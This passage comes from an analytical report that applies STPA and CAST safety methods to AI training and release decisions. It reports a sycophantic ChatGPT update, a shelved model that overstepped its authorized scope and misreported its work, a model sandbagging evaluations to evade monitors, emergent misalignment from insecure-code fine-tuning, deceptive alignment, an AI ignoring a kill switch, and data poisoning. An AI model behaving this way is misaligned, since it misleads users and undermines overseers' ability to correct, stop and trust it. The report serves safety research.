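The May post contains remedies for all three findings, although OpenAI does not sort them this way. OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which supplies feedback. It changed the control action by committing to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to be more critical of metrics that conflict with it, which addresses what managers believe.

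OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers outside the company would try some models and comment on them before release. It had not announced the April update because it expected the update to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. Users who know that a model has changed can more easily notice that its praise has become excessive, so announcements can also improve feedback.

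The items on the May list concern testing, approval and communication, and none of them governs how the training team adds a reward signal or combines several changes. In the April post, OpenAI did address training, saying that it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and refining its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment, but it still reflects users' approval, and a person may stay satisfied for months with an adviser who never disagrees.

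Neither post assigns a change to a named role, as CAST's fifth step requires.

By September 2026, OpenAI had given evaluation a more formal role. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, describes an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This evaluation can block a model even from internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the tests, with sections on deceiving users and on simulated conversations about mental health. The mental health section is closer to the danger of April 2025 than any check in the table above.

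Testing before release leaves the training team with a finished model to accept or reject. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. If such a rule had existed in April 2025 and covered ordinary updates, someone would have had to explain the thumbs-up signal while it was still easy to remove. However, OpenAI presented these as initial guidelines and was still developing a framework to put them into practice.

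Evaluation scores are also harder to trust with newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. Overall, the company's evaluations found the model less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Still, the result of a test may depend on the cooperation of the model being tested, so an investigator cannot conclude from a good score alone that the feedback was adequate.

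### Evaluation can be unsafe in four ways

Ordering and running a test is a control action, so all four types of unsafe control action apply to it. The examples here are set in the April update, but only some of them describe what happened.

- **Not provided.** The release managers do not order a sycophancy evaluation when an update adds a reward signal based on users' approval, so a flattering model reaches the public. This happened in April 2025.
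- **Provided, and unsafe.** The evaluation staff start an A/B test with ordinary users when nobody has checked the model for flattery, so people in the trial who are unwell receive replies that encourage them. This seems to have happened too, on a small scale. OpenAI ran its safety checks before such trials, but those checks did not measure flattery.
- **Too late.** The evaluation staff run the sycophancy test after the release is complete when the model already endorses harmful plans, so the public receives those replies until the result arrives. In April there was no such test to run late, and two days of monitoring after the release did its work.
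- **Stopped too soon.** The monitoring staff stop reviewing conversations a week after a release when users' emotional reliance on the model takes months to develop, so the model goes on encouraging that reliance. This one is hypothetical.

The last two need different remedies, although both concern time. The remedy for a late test is to schedule it before the release. Monitoring that stops too soon needs a rule for when it may end, based on how slowly the harm develops. In April the excessive praise was luckily visible within a weekend, but a fault that appeared only in long relationships with the chatbot would easily have gone unnoticed in two days of monitoring. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

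An investigator drawing the control structure also has to distinguish monitoring from the test order. Monitoring, like braking, has a duration, so it can be "stopped too soon". A one-time evaluation before release ends when it produces a result, so that category hardly applies unless the staff cut the evaluation short.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that stayed on the shelf

In September 2026, an evaluation did constrain a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

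Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved the model in a statement quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. She said the model had improved in some respects, such as "laziness", but fell a little short in staying within its scope and authorization and in telling users about the work it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it scored worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of each behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes a finding of deception to Jain, while the Milwaukee Sun attributes it to the Journal, with examples in which the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

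The decision can be written in the same form as the April statements: the release managers withheld approval when tests showed that the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work more than the previous version did. The managers had feedback on the relevant behaviour, a standard to compare it with, and the authority to act. In April 2025 they had the authority but no score for the relevant behaviour and no agreed standard for judging the testers' doubts.

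In April the positive signals outweighed the negative one. The mention of laziness shows that in September an improvement on one measure did not offset a decline on another, which is how a blocking test should work. It also suggests that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to let behaviour stop a release, at least in this case.

The comparison is limited because the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra fell within what OpenAI already measured. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its own predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, so a decline on that measure was easy to see. The problem in April 2025 was harder to catch because nobody had a measure for it, and a successful block on a known problem is weak evidence that the company would notice an unknown one. GPT-6.1 Astra was also a prominent launch, while OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update too subtle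 to announce.

The company's circumstances had also changed. Experimental models from OpenAI and other developers had recently breached safeguards, and OpenAI's chief executive had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. Those events gave managers reasons for caution unrelated to the tests. Anyone doing a CAST analysis of this decision would have to ask whether the same scores would have stopped the model's release a year earlier. Because nothing was released, there is no loss to prompt such an analysis, but organisations can learn as much from a control that worked as from one that failed.

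A company that withholds a model from the public must still decide whether its own staff may use it, which is a separate control action with its own hazards. Jain said that development had to be safe in both settings but that the bar for a release to users was extremely high, which implies a lower bar inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats the two stages separately and calls for alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use.

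OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The card includes a test called "Blocker Deception". An investigator looking at the later model would want to know how the developers corrected the earlier one's faults. If they changed the training and then tested on fresh tasks, the new scores are good feedback. But if they trained the model on the tests it had failed, its scores would improve even if its behaviour elsewhere did not, and the managers would again be approving a release on a measure the model had been trained to satisfy.

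## Fine-tuning on insecure code: a narrow data choice with broad effects

OpenAI's April 2025 update rewarded ChatGPT partly for pleasing people, and the model became too eager to please. In an experiment posted two months earlier, the link between training and behavior was less obvious. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, using training data that contained only code. The model also began to praise Nazi ideology and to suggest a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. This is a hard case for treating the choice of a dataset as a control action, because the danger is difficult to see by reading the data.

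### The experiment and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The original experiment trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security vulnerability, with no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks.

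The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful ("misaligned") answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of harmful answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

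The 20 per cent figure is probably too high as a general estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can hide which behaviours changed. Even 6 per cent is a lot for a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code.

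Three control datasets narrow down the cause.

| Training data | Possible cause it tests | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code | No |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Loss of the habit of refusing | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class | The code itself | No |

The last control matters most for CAST. The code is the same in both datasets, and only the requests differ. A reviewer who scanned the answers for vulnerabilities would grade both datasets the same, yet only one of them produced a model that recommends murder. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent. An assistant looks careless or malicious when it adds a security hole nobody asked for, but not when it supplies an insecure example for a lesson. The control shows that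 the request matters, but the role of intent is still a hypothesis.

A reviewer who also read the requests could tell the two datasets apart. But the dataset alone does not determine whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs, although only the random seed differed. Bad medical, financial or sports advice has produced the effect in much smaller models, so large size is not a general requirement. The format of the data also affects the result. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of three datasets but kept their content, and the effect fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

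### An evil character, or ordinary generalisation?

The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into separate features that people can often interpret. One feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

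In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The match makes sense, but it doesn't show that those stories created the features.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. In fine-tuned models, they found a strong link between how badly a model answered a question and how close the question was to the fine-tuning data. They found no consistent link in ordinary models told to be evil. They also identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent, which a single shared "evil" direction cannot explain. The two accounts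 may be more compatible than they seem, though, because Wang and colleagues found ten relevant features and a different pattern of bad behaviour for each dataset.

The remedies work, with reservations.

- **Good examples afterwards.** Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick repairs that turned out to depend largely on the length of the training answers, so an investigator should not assume that a fast repair is a deep one.
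- **Stopping early.** Betley and colleagues doubted that this would help, because one model's coding skill kept improving after its misalignment had begun. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven affected runs, a developer could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of the skill. Their evidence covers more models, but their "safe" point is the last one with no statistically significant harm, which is weaker than no harm.
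- **Training only the last layers.** Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that unsafe advice spread less to other subjects when they updated only a model's final three layers. The model could still learn the behaviour in the subject it trained on.

A model that passes a test after one of these remedies may still be misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three common mitigations reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

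### What the developers could have believed

None of these researchers uses CAST or STPA, so the reading that follows is an interpretation of their results. Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant on insecure code, perhaps for security testing, and later releases it for general use. A customer follows its advice about a medicine and is hurt. A first attempt at the unsafe control action might be "the team trains the model on insecure code". The teaching control shows that this is not always unsafe, so it needs a context:

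The fine-tuning team trains a very large model on examples in which users ask for ordinary code and the assistant returns vulnerable code. As a result, the assistant gives dangerous advice on other subjects.

This is a useful line in an STPA, where a possible path to the hazard is enough. But nobody can yet state exactly the condition that "very large" stands for, and the runs that differed only in their random seed suggest that no description of the data and the model would be enough to predict the effect. An analyst therefore cannot judge the team's choice of data from its content alone, and also has to say what the team could have believed about its effect.

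Before February 2025, a team could reasonably have believed that training a model on insecure code would only make it write insecure code. Betley and colleagues say that the broader effects surprised even researchers in the field. The team did have a reason to repeat its safety tests, because earlier research had shown that fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests. But the obvious test is whether the model refuses such requests, and models trained on insecure code usually still do. The team would have received reassuring feedback from a test that did not measure the broader effects.

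For that team, the main faults are a wrong process model and inadequate feedback, and the choice of data is only where the trouble started. A second unsafe control action is easier to hold someone responsible for:

> The release managers approve the assistant for general use when nobody has compared how it and the previous version answer ordinary questions, so customers receive dangerous advice.

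The team could have requested that comparison without foreseeing emergent misalignment, since any fine-tuning can make earlier test results out of date. Expecting them to have tested the model with questions about husbands or world domination would be hindsight bias.

The same choice looks different in 2026, after a widely discussed preprint and an article in *Nature*. The investigator should ask whether the team knew about the findings and, if so, why it didn't change its tests. The investigator should also check whether the team knew what was in the data. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was wrong. A team that inherits a dataset from another group could miss a problem on that scale if nobody inspects a sample.

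### Forecasts before and during training

The case for blaming the choice of data itself would be stronger if developers could have predicted the effect with little effort. Several groups have tried to predict it.

Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give worse answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. A developer can use this distance to identify which questions to worry about if the training does cause harm, but not to predict whether it will.

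Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the side effects of training on datasets that looked harmless. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data predicted any. Their method feeds an average of the data's internal representation into the model before training and measures how its answers change. It did better on biases, but it forecast almost the same rate of unsafe answers for secure code (45.05 per cent) as for insecure code (44.85 per cent). After training, the secure-code model was less safe than the insecure-code model. Their safety test used attack prompts, so it may well have missed emergent misalignment.

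Mukherjee and colleagues forecast from a trained model instead. They fine-tuned five models in many ways and compared the rate of bad answers in the training subject with the rate in another subject. The two rates fit a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are constants for a given pair of subjects. Once a developer knows the constants, they can test a model in the training subject and estimate its rate in the other. When the researchers left a model out of the fit and then predicted its results, the line explained a median of 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 per cent for sycophancy. For sycophancy the two rates were also roughly equal, so in April 2025 OpenAI might have learned a good deal about flattery in other subjects by testing for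 it in one. However, the researchers trained on advice, and the constants for insecure code have not yet been measured.

The toxic persona feature may give an earlier warning of misalignment than ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw its activation rise when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their tests still showed no misalignment. A developer who monitored it in late 2025 would have had feedback that no team had a year before.

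### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

After an incident, an investigator may want to know which examples were responsible. Training data attribution tries to answer this without retraining the model for every example. A common estimate is

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\,\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

where φ measures the behaviour, ℓ(*z*) is the model's error on example *z*, and ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. The matrix *H* describes how the total error curves. The formula estimates how much the behaviour would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

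*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) checked such influence estimates by retraining. Fine-tuning a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45 per cent. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth ranked most influential lowered it to 40 per cent, and removing the fifth ranked least influential raised it to almost 55. With 12 training runs for each condition, the ranking clearly reflects real differences between the examples.

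The evidence is nevertheless poor support for blaming particular examples. A random 5 per cent of the data was enough to produce the full effect, so the model would still have become misaligned if almost any hundred examples had been removed. Paulo and colleagues also could not fully explain why some examples mattered more, because obvious wrongness and overconfidence accounted for only part of the difference. The evidence does support a finding about the decision to use the dataset.

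An investigator without access to the developer's model might use a similar open model instead, but this works less well. Influence scores from different models agreed only moderately on car advice and sometimes disagreed outright on career and educational advice.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard method often selects training data for its surface resemblance to the answer. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned privacy and identity checks, it selected data about legal terms and tax relief. Measuring influence on an internal direction for "evil" gave more relevant results. Either method took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the preparation of *H*. A shortcut that skips these calculations took under a minute, but it sometimes failed when the training subject was far from the bad behaviour, as it is in emergent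 misalignment.

Behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used in the April update, is harder still to trace to its source. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause by rewarding a small model for answering one nonsense word with another. A method that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by the size of the parameter change did as well as the best attribution method in two of three runs. Scores for individual outputs changed from run to run. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded outputs cut the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random outputs had no effect.

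Retraining without the suspect data, or with the requests rewritten as in the teaching control, therefore gives better evidence when an investigator has the resources to do it, as relabelling did in the hospital case. But retraining can show only that the data caused the behaviour. To determine whether the developers could have foreseen this, the investigator needs dated documents, test plans and interviews.

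Both kinds of evidence depend on good records. Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes, short codes computed from each output, so he had to generate new outputs to study. An investigator can use a hash to check that a text is unchanged, but cannot recover the text from it.

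## Lists of AI causal factors and where they place training

The main fault in the insecure-code case was a false belief about what training does to a model. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list false beliefs of this kind among the ways people can lose control of a system that contains AI. They use "loss of control" in STAMP's sense, which covers any case where the system leaves its safety limits and is wider than the common meaning of an AI escaping from its developers. DeepSTPA and PHASE enlarge the control structure to include development, but Barrett and colleagues keep it very small and put their knowledge of AI into the last step of STPA, the search for causes.

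### One loop with an AI at the bottom

The loop has human controllers, such as employees of a company that provides an AI service. They send commands through actuators to the controlled process, a system that includes an AI, and sensors return information about that system. For each part of the loop, Barrett and colleagues asked how an advanced AI could lead to a loss of control.

| Part of the loop | Examples of what can go wrong | Where training appears |
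|---|---|---|
| Human controller: control algorithm | Regulation lags behind AI; operators depend on the system too much to switch it off; they drop a safeguard after a quiet period; they react too slowly | It does not |
| Human controller: process model | Operators are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or do not notice that conditions have changed | As the source of the false belief |
| Controlled process, including the AI | The AI ignores commands that conflict with its goals, or refuses one because obeying would be dangerous | As the unstated origin of those goals |
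| Actuators and sensors | The AI treats a genuine operator as an impostor, or sends back false information | Operators deploy a fine-tuned model |

The full table has 23 rows. Each links a cause to a control action, a hazard and a characteristic of AI, such as deception. This format partly addresses a warning in the *STPA Handbook* that analysts who list single factors, such as "loss of power", overlook how factors combine. But every row has the same placeholder hazard, an unmet safety constraint, so the analyst still has to supply the particular accident.

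Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, wants more guidance for newcomers who get stuck developing scenarios, and a way to review scenarios for gaps. A list of AI causal factors works well for getting newcomers started, but it does little to help reviewers find gaps, because they cannot tell from a list what is missing from it.

In one example, the control action is a kill switch, and the AI obeys only commands that do not interfere with its own goals. Barrett and colleagues classify this as an unsafe control action caused by the operators' flawed process model. That fits if the operators trusted the AI and left it running. If they pressed the switch and the AI ignored it, the command was right and the controlled process did not respond, which the handbook treats as a separate type of scenario. A CAST investigator has to find out whether the operators saw no reason to press the switch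 or pressed it and it did not work.

### Two goals that the tests could not tell apart

The first process-model scenario is the closest to the cases in earlier sections. The controller believes that the developers optimised the AI for a goal X. Because X was difficult to specify exactly, the training reward encoded a slightly different goal, X′, and the tests did not distinguish between the two. In conditions where X and X′ require different behaviour, the AI follows X′ and causes a hazard. Barrett and colleagues call this outer misalignment.

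They describe the scenario in prose, and the closest rows of the full table cover only an AI whose goals differ from the intended ones. The patient-selection algorithm fits the scenario well, with need as X and cost as X′, so it can show what a complete row would contain.

| Column | Entry for the patient-selection algorithm |
|---|---|
| Phase | Operations |
| Hazard | Patients with complex needs miss out on places that go to less sick patients |
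| Control action | Withdrawing the algorithm |
| Type | Unsafe control action, not provided |
| Causal factor | Flawed process model |
| Detail | The administrators believe that the score ranks patients by need, but the training label was cost, and the industry's tests also measured cost |
| Characteristic of AI | Outer misalignment |

The entries on the label and the tests rest on good evidence, but the administrators' belief is an assumption that interviews would have to confirm. The larger problem is that the row ends at that belief and includes the engineers who chose the label only as its unnamed source. An investigator who worked from this row alone might recommend giving the hospital better information and leave the label unchanged.

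The DeepSTPA paper, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), explains that information about a traditional system's operation may be enough to find the causes of its hazards, but the root causes of a machine-learning failure can lie in data management, the model's architecture or its training.

The investigator also has to ask why the tests could not tell the goals apart. Suppose that they call for different behaviour in a fraction *p* of real situations. If the developer draws *n* test cases at random from real use, the chance that none of them reveals a difference is

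$$P(\text{no difference seen}) = (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that testing misses the difference between the goals is 37 per cent with 1,000 cases and 5 per cent with 3,000, so more testing would probably have solved the problem. But if every test case comes from conditions in which the goals agree, the chance is 100 per cent however many there are. In the hospital case, even testing on the right patients would not have helped, because the industry's tests scored the algorithms on X′.

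In two other scenarios, the controller has the same false belief and the same good test results. In inner misalignment, the reward is right but the AI learns a different goal during training. In deceptive alignment, the AI recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until detection is unlikely. The term "flawed process model" covers all three scenarios, although they need different remedies. An investigator with access to the training set-up can correct the reward and retrain, as Obermeyer's team did with the label. If the behaviour persists over several retraining runs, the reward was probably not the main cause. Deception is harder to find because it takes tests that the AI cannot recognise.

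### Fine-tuning as something operators do

Barrett and colleagues also list commands that operators might give while the system is in use, such as changing the system prompt, adding safeguards to the interface that other programs use to reach the AI, or shutting the system down. Another is to deploy a new or fine-tuned AI to manage one that is misbehaving, so training can also be part of a command given during operation.

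This placement hides the people who do the training. Barrett and colleagues note that software updates may involve teams of people, but those teams belong to the actuator, the part of the loop that carries out commands. If operators ask for an update to fix one fault, and the team's training examples make the model worse at everything else, the diagram represents this as a reasonable command that the actuator executed badly. The investigator would then look for delays and transmission errors and might never ask what the team believed about its examples, so a team that chooses its own data needs its own place in the control structure.

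The one worked example, which is hypothetical, has the same difficulty. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with what they learn from other sources. They can push upgrades, including fine-tuned ones, or change the terms that the agent looks for. Development affects the outcome in at least three ways:

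- The controllers upgrade the agent when it does not need upgrading, which may cause errors elsewhere.
- The agent's developers trained it to value privacy highly, so it does not flag chats when a flag would identify the people in them. The controllers do not know this.
- Testing and approval delay an update while the suspects adopt new code words.

The privacy scenario is the most useful for CAST. Somebody chose that training, perhaps for good reasons, and the choice became dangerous when the agency gave the agent a different job. But the diagram has no box for the developers and no arrow for a warning from them to the agency. In the scenario about delay, a harmful version stays in use because of the time spent on evaluation. This is the opposite problem from the GPT-4o case, where a missing evaluation let a harmful update through.

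One of the example's unsafe control actions has a belief in place of its context: a controller takes the agent out of operation, "believes the AI agent is safe for use" and reinstates it. A corrected version would be:

> The controllers end the agent's suspension when it still misses planned bombings, so a threat goes unidentified.

Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, and many of its rows fitted the case. This is weak evidence, since they wrote the table, invented the system and did not compare their analysis with one done without the table. They acknowledge that the table covers only the operating phase of the simplest loop, call it preliminary and non-exhaustive, and do not claim that it is the best possible framework. They also leave out management and regulators, AI that acts as a controller, and people who deliberately undermine control.

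### Poisoned training data

STPA-Sec, the version of STPA for security, deals with people who deliberately undermine control. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, two of whom also wrote the CAST analysis of the hospital algorithm, name three kinds of attack on AI that traditional systems do not face: malicious prompts, printed patterns that make a vision model misclassify what it sees, and poisoned training data. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) describes two ways to poison the data. Attackers can manipulate it directly, or they can put malicious content on web pages that a developer's software will later collect.

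Poisoning is a new route to a kind of cause that the handbook already covers. Once analysts have found a possible flaw in a control algorithm, they ask whether and how an adversary could have introduced it. They also ask whether an adversary could inject, spoof or tamper with a command or feedback. Poisoning is unusually easy to use because the developer collects the poisoned material and trains on it, so the attacker never has to enter the developer's computers.

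An analyst might instead draw the attacker as an unauthorised controller of the model. Unlike a dataset, the attacker has a goal, but Leveson's conditions for control also include the ability to affect the process and a way to observe it. Someone who plants a web page may never learn whether the developer collected it or a filter removed it. At best, the attacker can question the model after its release and try again before the next one, which is closer to influence than to control. An intruder who can edit the training set and watch the results is much closer to being a controller.

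For CAST, the choice matters less than it seems. The attacker will not give an interview or carry out a recommendation, so the investigator learns more from the people who let the data in. Their unsafe control action might be:

> The data team adds web pages to the training set when attackers have altered them, so the model misses threats that the attackers want it to miss.

Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one remedy may prevent both. This is often true, but it can fail for training data because an attacker can choose a fault that the developer's check will miss. If a quarter of a dataset is wrong by accident, a reviewer who reads 20 random examples will miss every wrong one only about once in 300 attempts. If an attacker plants 100 examples among a million, the same reviewer will miss all of them more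 than 99 per cent of the time. The developer needs a different check for attacks, such as recording where each example came from and who could have changed it.

Walsh and colleagues also ran a wargame about a drone swarm guarding a military base. The defending team used STPA-Sec to choose protections, and the attacking team used a modified form of it to plan attacks. The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 would have succeeded at least partly. The slides describe 20 of the attacks, and none of those involves training data, although it is listed as a new target at the start of the presentation. The closest one would have corrupted the agent's memory with false alarms while the drones were in use.

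The control diagram probably contributed to this. It includes the operator, the agent, the flight control system and the vision model, but not the people who trained the vision model or the data they used. The attackers worked from their own sketch of the system's responsibilities, all of which also concerned flight and surveillance. They may have thought poisoning was impractical, and this was a single exercise. Still, prompts about AI are easier to overlook when the diagram omits the parts of the system they concern.

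### An AI that influences its own tests

Contaminated data can also come from inside an AI company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI coding agent working inside a generic company, based on public documents, that develops such agents. They asked how the company's staff could lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. (Fillingham also worked on the Barrett table.)

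One of their eight hazards is that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. Three constraints follow from it:

1. People must establish and maintain these things independently of the system.
2. If the system has influenced them, the company must detect this and stop using the affected material until it has an independent replacement.
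3. If the company has already made safety decisions with that material and losses have occurred, it must find every affected assessment, discard its conclusions, evaluate the system again and correct the decisions that relied on it.

No controller in the STPA control structure is responsible for enforcing the first constraint. The three controllers are the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent, and they control the company's code. None of them selects training data or designs an evaluation. The hazard is listed for only one unsafe control action, the agent writing harmful code.

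Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA, a related method that looks for gaps in early plans, to examine what developers and regulators have published. Training appears twice in their model. An executive decides how intensive training may be, but the sources include no feedback for that decision. Staff who respond to an incident can also update the training pipeline. The model leaves out the training work between the executive's decision and any such update.

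Their third method, FRAM, models how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. It gave the clearest account of how an agent could influence its own tests. The agent writes code, the company adds it to the shared code, and the agent reads that code before its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgements, including any systematic mistakes, without anyone breaking a rule. The mistakes reach the agent through what it reads while working, but they would also enter the training data if the company later trained a model on the same code.

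In another pattern, the company replaces the model, and the new one behaves differently at once while the monitors still have settings that suited the old one. In CAST terms this would be asynchronous evolution, and the investigator would ask who approved the replacement and whether anyone had to adjust the monitors first.

These patterns are possibilities that nobody has yet confirmed at a real company. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same documents. In the STPA part, a language model drafted about 250 scenarios and a second instance grouped them into about 30 types, which the researchers present as candidates. One type is accurate feedback about the wrong property, which fairly describes the A/B test that OpenAI relied on in April 2025.

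The third constraint carries over to CAST most directly because it applies after a loss. An investigator could use it to trace which approvals depended on a contaminated test. This would require the company to keep records of which tests the agent wrote or changed and which release decisions used them.

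## What counts as a controller, a control action or feedback in the training pipeline

A coding agent that writes some of its own tests has two roles in a control loop, as the controlled process and as a source of feedback about itself. Training data has even more roles. The table compares where the main analyses in earlier sections put data, people, training and evaluation in the control structure. OpenAI and Betley's team drew no control structures, so the rows for their two cases are interpretations.

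| Case | Data | People | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Past claims, best read as feedback | Engineers and administrators are controllers | Control action | Absent |
| DeepSTPA, braking agent | Travels along the control arrows between stages | Developers act at each stage | A stage in the loop | A stage in the loop |
| PHASE, sepsis warning | Controlled process in one diagram, input in the next | Data and model teams are controllers | Decisions by the model team | Feedback |
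| GPT-4o update | User ratings, used as a reward signal | Training team, evaluation staff and release managers are controllers | Control action | The order is a control action, the score is feedback |
| Insecure code | Content of a command | Fine-tuning team and release managers are controllers | Control action | Feedback that missed the broad effects |
| Chat-monitoring agent | Absent | Operators are controllers; trainers are hidden in the actuator | Part of an update that operators order | A cause of delay |
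| Trail recommender | Absent | Data scientists are controllers | Replaced by the choice of model version | Feedback from users and a dashboard |

The worked example in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is an app that suggests hiking routes using another company's language model. The app's data scientists do not train the model, but they control it by changing the model version or the prompts. One unsafe control action is upgrading the model without enough analysis, which might happen because the data scientists trust the new version and do not check how it works with the service that supplies the trail information. Many companies that use AI also rely on another company's model. After an accident at one of them, an investigator can examine the choice of model version there but has to ask the supplier about the training data.

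Most of the differences between the rows depend on which moment the analyst looked at. In the track-inspection example, the photographs are the controlled process while a data team is deleting the blurred ones, and the content of a command when the training team feeds them to the training program. Reports from repair crews are feedback about the rails when they reach the engineers, but they become part of a command if the engineers use them as next year's labels. An investigator therefore has to assign a dataset's role separately for each decision. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the method still requires such judgements but lets other people check them.

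### The update rule as a control loop

Diagrams alone cannot settle whether training data is itself a controller. It helps to look at the calculation that a computer repeats during training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D)$$

Here *D* is the data and *L* the loss on it. Subtracting the gradient ∇*L* moves the parameters θ towards a lower loss, and the step size η sets how far each update goes. If the loss is half the squared difference between the model's output and the label, averaged over *n* examples, the gradient is

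$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)$$

These two lines contain every part of a control loop:

- The label *y* is the goal, like the temperature on a thermostat's dial.
- The model's current output *f*(*x*) is the feedback.
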